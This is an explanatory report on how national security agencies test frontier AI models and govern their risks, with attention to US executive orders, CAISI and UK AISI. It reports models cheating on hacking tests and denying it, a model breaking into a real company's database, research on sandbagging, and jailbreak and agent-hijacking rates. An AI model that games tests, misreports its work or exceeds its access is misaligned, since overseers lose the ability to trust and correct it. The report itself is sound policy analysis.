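# National security agencies and frontier AI risk: how they assess it and whether security priorities make AI safer

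## The agencies, the risks and what would count as a safety outcome

National security agencies gather intelligence, guard government secrets and defend a country's networks and weapons against hostile states and criminals. Since about 2023, several of them, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, have also assessed artificial intelligence. They test whether the most capable models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, sometimes before the developer releases the models, and they try to stop foreign states from stealing them. Many current and former officials think this work, together with an American lead over China, is a better response to AI's dangers than slowing its development. Critics doubt that this approach addresses dangers that do not come from an enemy.

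Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on the internet. Any fixed definition of the frontier goes out of date quickly because models keep improving. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report written largely by Chinese researchers, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which depends only on whether a model's cyber skills meet a classified threshold, so a model with alarming biology skills could fall outside it.

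### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a gang that has a model write its ransomware. An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails to work as its developer or user meant it to. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop or correct.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists loss of control under malfunctions and defines it narrowly as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A looser definition is more useful for judging agencies because it also covers small episodes from which people recover, such as an AI agent that works around a block and carries on for hours before anyone manages to shut it off. The cause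 researchers worry about most is misalignment, a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

Some cases will involve both misuse and loss of control. The UK's AI Security Institute has a risk category called "autonomous systems" that covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who releases a hacking agent and then cannot call it back would be an example of both. The distinction still matters because it helps an agency decide where to look. Misuse involves an adversary whom the agency can try to identify and deny the tool, while loss of control may involve only a developer who has misjudged its own system.

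### Safety and security

Writers on AI often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent, using an example borrowed from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it from what he receives to detect accidental garbling. On this account, noise is a safety problem, while Eve, who deliberately alters the message, is a security problem. However good the checksum is, Eve can attach a new one that matches her altered message, so Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key.

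Bengio and colleagues instead call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. This broader definition of safety is fairer for judging security agencies. If safety covered only unintended harm, an agency that kept a terrorist from getting usable instructions for a pathogen would have done nothing for safety, and the definition would settle the question before any evidence was considered. So safety here means avoiding harm from any cause, and security means protection against adversaries.

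Protecting a model's weights from theft serves both security and safety. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a copy of them is nearly a copy of the model. A thief can train away the refusals the developer put in, run the model unmonitored, and ignore any later correction or recall. Bengio and colleagues give poor cybersecurity as an example of a risk factor because it helps malicious actors obtain a system and misuse it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) argues more generally that security is often a precondition of safety. Governments have acted to protect models. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

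An AI model can be secure but unsafe. In a case that is hypothetical as far as anyone knows, a company trains a model that has picked up aims its developers did not intend, and protects it perfectly. No rival knows that it exists and no intruder has touched its weights. The model passes the usual tests of security (confidentiality, integrity, availability). The company then has it write much of the code for its successor. The security measures don't fix the flaw, and the secrecy probably makes things worse, since outside researchers who might have spotted it never see the model. Lin and colleagues describe a less extreme case, a medical system that is protected against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. They also note that security and safety can conflict directly, because openness about how a model works helps people debug it but also helps attackers find its weak points.

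### Who does what

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has two missions, foreign signals intelligence (roughly, intercepting communications) and the protection of national security systems. Both give it an interest in models that can find software flaws, because such a model threatens American networks and would help the agency against foreign ones. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that the agency had taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing program.

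The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is AI companies' main point of contact with the US government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a newer name because presidential orders have required federal agencies since late September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". On that page, the center promises to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control is not among them, although CAISI also looks for backdoors and covert malicious behavior in adversaries' systems. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI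 expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide.

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose members pool expertise for joint risk assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the initial members when the taskforce began in November 2024: the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part.

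The Energy Department's laboratories matter because some of them design and maintain nuclear weapons, so their staff can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is right. Most staff at AI companies cannot, and they could not lawfully look up the answer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

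The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities defend theirs. In September 2026 it joined the NSA and the FBI in warning that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs) on an industrial scale.

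The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies. On October 4, 2026, Trump put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a federal AI task force as well, the "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Trump said its purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. In *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) found that in practice it was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

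Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the Cabinet Office, not an intelligence agency. It studies the risks of advanced AI on the government's behalf, tests models and develops mitigations. It draws on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which ministers described to the UK Parliament as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI. MI5, the domestic security service, counters espionage, so it is responsible for countering the theft of models and research.

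In China, the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, while the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews many public AI services before launch. Neither publishes much of what it concludes about frontier models. The views of research bodies are easier to find out. Staff at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, for example, helped write the World Internet Conference report, which rates misuse and crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks. The report places loss of control among catastrophic risks whose triggers nobody yet understands well, and recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. It gives its writers' own views, not the Chinese state's, and does not cover military uses.

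### Pausing, pacing and the dispute

A pause is a halt in the development of more capable models, by one country or by agreement among several. Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress for a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the start of December 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed without halting it, for instance by having a company wait some months before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

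People disagree about whether security work can replace slowing AI development. Supporters argue that a country which finds dangerous abilities early, patches its networks and guards its models gets much of the protection of a pause, without giving the lead to a rival who would never have paused. Opponents reply that loss of control involves no adversary to keep out. They also argue that testing only shows that a problem exists, and models keep improving while somebody works on solving it. UK AISI, which supports testing, concedes in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that this gap "is growing fast". If so, more testing on its own would mainly improve understanding of the gap.

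The sides are less clearly divided than this suggests, because halting one line of research can evidently be a security measure too. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described a security agency that was itself trying to slow AI. According to news reports, the NSA had asked AI companies to pause research into breaking encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported the agency's denial, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had made the request.

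### A yardstick in five rungs

A safety outcome is an observable reduction in the chance or size of harm from an AI system, whoever or whatever causes the harm. The worst harms are rare or have never happened, so nobody can simply count them before and after an agency gets involved. It helps to look for steps on the way, arranged as a ladder:

1. Testers find a hazard, meaning something with the potential to cause harm.
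2. The developer fixes it.
3. The developer changes or delays a release.
4. Incidents fall.
5. Pressure to race falls.

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Testers can find a flaw that the developer does not fix, and a developer can delay a release by a month and then ship the same model.

Every rung also needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. An agency's contribution is the harm that would have followed without its work minus the harm that follows with it, and nobody ever observes the first quantity. Researchers make a similar comparison for models. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Uplift studies estimate it by comparing how well people do a task with the model and without it, for example with only an internet connection. CAISI's draft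 guide to such studies is open for public comment until February 2027. Judging an agency takes the same kind of comparison, but to estimate how much risk its work removed that others would have left in place.

When government testers discover a hazard, their contribution should be measured against what the company's own testers and outside researchers would have found. If government testers report ten flaws in a model and the company would have found eight of them before release, the government contributed the other two, plus any time it saved on the eight. Its share should be largest where the test depends on secrets, as with nuclear weapons, and smaller for ordinary software flaws, which many people look for. A test that finds no hazards is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities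 could go unnoticed. Outsiders also cannot check classified tests, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticizes the June order's secret benchmark on similar grounds.

A fix counts as a safety outcome if it holds and the developer would not have made it unprompted. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch for one weakness can open another, so a company's claim to have fixed a problem needs a second test, preferably by somebody else.

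An agency's effect on a release should be measured against what the company would have done anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies chose to add safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An agency that later asks for the same safeguards has changed little. The same comparison applies to delays. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, envisages voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners. If the company would have spent that month on its own tests, the release date does not move. If the date does move, the delay counts as a safety gain only if somebody uses the time, for example to patch hospital software, before a comparable model becomes available for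 anyone to download.

Incident counts come closer to measuring actual harm, but they are hard to interpret. More people use AI every year and give it riskier tasks, so incidents can rise even while each use gets safer. Better reporting also raises the count. Reporting is still limited, and fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Several years without a catastrophe prove very little, because they were likely anyway.

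The last rung concerns what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which competitors drop precautions to gain an advantage. It is the hardest to measure and the one where security work could most easily do harm. Strong protection against theft might calm a government that fears losing its lead overnight, but constant warnings about a rival's progress might increase that fear. The same offices often do both jobs. For example, NIST (2026) listed both protecting American AI and tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas. Nobody can measure the pressure to race directly, so the available signs are indirect, such as whether companies shorten their testing when a competitor releases first and whether governments that distrust each other will still discuss limits.

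## What the agencies' own documents say

An agency's mandate sets out which hazards it should look for, so it is good evidence of its government's priorities. President Biden issued the most detailed American mandate for testing AI models in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Between those dates, official interest in AI-assisted hacking grew, while interest in AI systems that act on their own faded from most publicly available documents.

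### Biden's division of labor

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided testing by hazard and by level of secrecy. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would run unclassified tests with the developers' consent, before and after release. Agencies with classified knowledge would test for the hazards they understood best. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a test for only one of these hazards.

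| Hazard | Who was to test for it under the 2024 memorandum | Test under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute (unclassified); NSA (classified) | Classified benchmark, with a threshold set by the NSA's director |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | None |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute (unclassified); Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified tests | None |
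| System autonomy | AI Safety Institute | None |
| Discrimination, privacy and other rights | AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | None |

Biden gave most of these offices deadlines. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department also had 120 days to prepare tests for nuclear risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. The department would test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training that can bring out abilities the developer has suppressed). It had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

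Work on chemical and biological weapons was less advanced, and the agencies had 210 days just to plan classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development, a real danger when a government simulates an attack to see whether a chatbot would help.

System autonomy was the item closest to loss of control. Within 180 days, the institute was to test at least two unreleased models for several abilities, including carrying out malicious behavior autonomously and automating the development of other dangerous models. Such tests don't show whether a model that can run a cyberattack by itself would start one unasked. To find that out, testers have to watch what it does when nobody has told it to misbehave. Still, Biden recognized in the memorandum's opening section that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent".

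Other agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president at least once a year. Its report would cover what testers had found, whether the models needed fixes, whether the fixes worked and whether the testing methods were good enough. These reports would have been evidence for the first two rungs of the ladder, hazards found and hazards fixed, but they would have gone to the president and other officials, and the institute had no duty to publish them.

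Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University and argued that safety gives a competitive advantage. Uncertainty makes people cautious, he said, so soldiers and analysts will adopt a system sooner if they trust it, much as safety standards let early trains run faster. This is plausible for systems the government itself uses, but it gives less support to a precaution that only adds delay, such as a long pause to study a model that might be deceiving its testers.

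Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, but the memorandum remained in effect until June 5, 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It requires the systems they use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is controllable if people can monitor it and take corrective action, and steerable if they can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives. Alignment researchers would recognize both aims, and Trump told agencies to prioritize research on them. But nothing in the public text calls for checking a company's model for these properties before the company uses it internally or sells it to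 other customers.

One clause could make a faulty model harder to correct. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that agency staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable, since no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment during a war. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a model would apparently need government approval to fix or withdraw it.

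### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of the order is about defending computers. Trump told agencies to harden federal networks and to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to cybersecurity tools. He also ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. If a developer does delay a release, these agencies and operators could use the time to strengthen their defenses. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

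Section 3 of the White House order covers frontier models. First, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for scoring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" on standard tasks. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The NSA's director then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.

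Because the threshold is secret, a developer that wants to know whether its model qualifies has to ask the government. The voluntary scheme lets it ask while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the government can preview it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The government also helps the developer choose the trusted partners who get early access next, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A water utility's security contractor, for example, might use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities before criminals have a similar tool.

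The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. It sets no standard that a model must meet and gives nobody the power to demand a fix. Officials who find a hazard can share their assessment with the developer and try to persuade it to fix the problem.

The final clause of section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep any such power they have under other laws. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system.

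The threshold covers a model that poses biological, chemical, nuclear or loss-of-control risks only if the model is also very good at hacking. Often it will be, because the most capable models tend to be strong at many things, and hacking skill is one of the abilities that would make a model hard to contain. A cyber threshold may well cover most of the general-purpose models worth worrying about, but the order doesn't require any other tests of those models.

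The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety (aligning models with human values) to AI security (protecting models from threats such as cyberattacks). It also described weaknesses that would remain whichever hazard the government chose. A major developer might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models would also be a better target for spies.

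### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary scheme, and a White House official told Axios that they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then chose not to publish the scheme. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so even American allies would have to guess how the policy worked.

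The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but withheld (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). There is a decent case for classifying a hacking benchmark, because if it were public, a developer could train its model to the test and an adversary could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. It is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing which officials review a model or what a company may do if it disagrees with them.

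The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner wrote about it. In early December, VandeHei reported that the administration was still keeping its heavier regulation of AI models secret.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people who described them for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, the framework limits who can use a model and requires it to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who opens it. Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Companies with less advanced systems will probably not be included.

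According to leaked details, officials at a White House meeting in August encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That timing suits tests for misuse by customers, who will get the finished product. It does little about a model that causes trouble earlier, while the company is training it or using it to write code for its successor, which is when loss of control could well begin.

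The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Yet testing before release is most valuable for these models, because an open model, unlike a closed one, cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. One can defend the exclusion on the ground that the strongest models are usually closed, and that the government can test an open model like anybody else once it is out.

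It is unclear whether the framework and the order cover the same models. The leaked definition refers to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which could include biology, rather than to a cyber threshold. Axios found no clear definition of either phrase. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, preferred to describe covered models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Outsiders also cannot tell how many developers take part. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies in the program, DiMolfetta reported.

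### Two institutes and their new names

In February 2025, Britain became the first country to remove "safety" from its institute's name. The government said the renamed AI Security Institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change.

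Kyle was largely right about loss of control. The institute kept researching alignment and control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do). In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with about £15 million to fund outside researchers. Its December 2025 report on frontier AI trends had a section on loss of control. This is the best documentary evidence that a government body can call its work "security" and still study dangers that involve no enemy. Research on bias and other social harms lost the most from the change.

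Congress allotted the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, while the British institute had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26 and more than 100 technical staff. Alignment research is expensive and rarely helps with a model due for release next month, so a testing office as small as the American one would probably have done less of it whatever it was called.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who renamed the American institute in June 2025, was much blunter than Kyle. He said censorship and regulation had been used for too long "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He said the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping it secure by national security standards. NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would stay within NIST, the government's standards institute.

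ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists the center's new tasks. They still cover the cyber, biological and chemical hazards in the 2024 memorandum, but no longer include system autonomy or testing for discrimination and other threats to civil rights. The center must now also assess international competition in AI and the adoption of foreign systems. If its priorities follow its mandate, it should have become better at comparing American models with Chinese ones and less interested in whether models stay under control.

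Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center continued to test models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with more developers, which NIST (2026) said allowed for testing in classified environments. Around the same time, Chris Fall became director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lost the job within four days.

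A week after Trump signed the June order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

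Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure critical systems, but he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He defended openness as a matter of security and competition with China, and did not argue that the public needs the reports to check on American developers.

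CAISI has since published again. NIST lists a joint exercise with UK AISI and evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026. The pause may have been short, or it may never have applied to foreign models. The list has changed since 2024, when the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of a model before its deployment. Every entry since the renaming that names a particular model covers one from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The public can read only a small part of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations, and that part tilts toward Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

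The center's work on methods is easier to find and somewhat broader. It has published documents on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring models after release. A recent one covers preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, before customers or criminals have access to the model. Someone at the center is evidently still considering accidents at the developer, even though the list of tasks omits them.

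### Threat assessments

Mandates set out what governments ask agencies to do, but the agencies describe their own concerns, or at least those they are willing to make public, in their threat assessments.

The agencies agree most about hacking. Britain's NCSC judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make cyber intrusions more effective and more frequent up to 2027, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in that time. In June 2026, the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took a more urgent tone in a joint call to action. Frontier AI could find and exploit weaknesses "at unprecedented speed and scale", according to *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. The chiefs also said that assumptions about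 cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*.

The agencies gave familiar advice to organizations that might be attacked: disconnect systems that need no connection, patch faster, deal with obsolete equipment and use AI for defense. Following it would reduce harm whether the attacker was a person or an AI. For example, a hospital that patches its software is harder to break into, both for a criminal and for an AI agent that has escaped its test environment.

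American intelligence agencies have put more weight on competition. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected the Chinese military to use language models for deception and network attacks. Because the assessment covers foreign threats, it is unlikely to discuss worries about American models and shows little about how seriously the agencies take loss of control. It does show which kinds of AI danger the agencies report to Congress in their main public report.

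The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, went further in October 2025. In his annual speech on threats to Britain, he raised the possible future risk of autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight and control. He said he was broadly optimistic about technology and was not forecasting a Hollywood film, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even unintentionally. MI5 exists to stop spies and terrorists, so it is striking that its head saw AI with no human enemy behind it as part of the job. He announced no program or budget for the problem in the speech.

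Six cybersecurity agencies issued more practical advice on April 30, 2026, about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human checking. Australia's agency led the work, joined by the NSA, CISA and their Canadian, British and New Zealand counterparts. According to the summary in NSA (2026), the guidance covers conventional security problems, such as an agent with too many permissions, and "behavior risks", including goal misalignment, deceptive behavior and specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. The agencies recommended introducing agents gradually, monitoring them closely and keeping people in charge.

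Official security guidance therefore now covers loss of control, though it uses a different term. The agencies treat it as a problem for the organization that installs an agent, which can restrict the agent's permissions or remove it. Those precautions are sensible for a bank, but they will not help much if the flaw arose in training and thousands of customers have installed the same model, because only the developer can correct the flaw.

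China's main public framework is more explicit about the danger of losing control of AI than Trump's June order is. A national standards committee issued the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and listed, among more ordinary dangers, the possibility that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. The second version, a year later, added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. The framework is only guidance, however, and such a principle requires no sacrifice from a government until an official has to delay a profitable model because of it.

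### Stricter in practice

The American documents understate how much the government intervenes. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary preview of up to 30 days and states that section 3 creates no licensing power. VandeHei did not report what legal authority officials used to reject a model, and the order gives them none.

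## What government tests of AI models have found

Outsiders cannot see what the NSA finds when it examines an unreleased model, so most of the evidence comes from civilian testers, who also keep many of their results private. By December 2025, UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced models and had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The published results show that testers regularly find hazards and that companies fix some of them. In July 2026, one of UK AISI's tests put people who were not involved in it at risk.

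### How an evaluation runs

Developers in Britain and the United States give government testers access to their models voluntarily. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Testers usually send prompts to a model running on the developer's computers. This model may be unfinished or have different safeguards from the public version. Testers often cannot train it further, although a thief with a copy of the weights could. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives this limit on training as one reason its results may understate what models can do. The US government also has little time, at most 30 days under the White House's voluntary scheme.

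Testers choose which harms to test for. UK AISI covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. Testers can't test for dangers they haven't thought of. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that it had never tested how its models behave in a hacking exercise that both lacked a legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. By then, one of its models had broken into a real company's database during such an exercise.

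For most harms, testers have a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark. In hacking, these are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of text. A benchmark is easy to repeat, but the score depends on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run programs and use tools. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold and raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, and a hostile state could spend much longer.

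Developers can also tune a model to a public benchmark, or the benchmark's answers can leak into the training data. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why private tests help. On a well-known public test of software engineering, the model scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, NIST reported. The private test may simply be harder, but the public scores alone would have made the two models look nearly equal. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

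UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks and caught all five, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). How testers score cheating can change a result far more than statistical uncertainty does. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

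Benchmarks mostly test single skills. To find out whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack, testers put it in a cyber range, a simulated network with built-in weaknesses. They also have experts pose as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. A technique that gets past them is called a jailbreak, or a universal jailbreak if it works for many kinds of forbidden request. A larger or more patient group might succeed where a few experts fail, and any answers the experts do extract may be wrong, or useless to a beginner.

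Uplift studies directly test how much models help beginners. UK AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for work with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group succeeded, which is odds of 1 to 4, then 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 percent of the model group succeeded, with an interval from 41 to 66 percent. Writing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. UK AISI says that novices with a model have managed hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it has released few details.

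Staff with security clearances take over questions that require classified knowledge. Finally, the testers report to the developer, which decides what to fix. Even an excellent test achieves little if the developer gets the report too late to make changes before launch.

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The search relied on the reasoning that models write down as they work, so it could have missed sandbagging that a model didn't write about.

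### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20 percent more hacking and software engineering tasks than DeepSeek's best. The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

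The first of these security results is easier to interpret because NIST gave both rates. For the other, NIST gave only a ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 96 percent against 8 percent, and a business would react very differently to the two.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". The results are more useful for choosing a supplier than for assessing the risk from terrorists. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and OpenAI does the same for gpt-oss, one of the four American models, so a determined attacker could remove the refusals from either company's open model. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

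CAISI has also tested models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so defenders had a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

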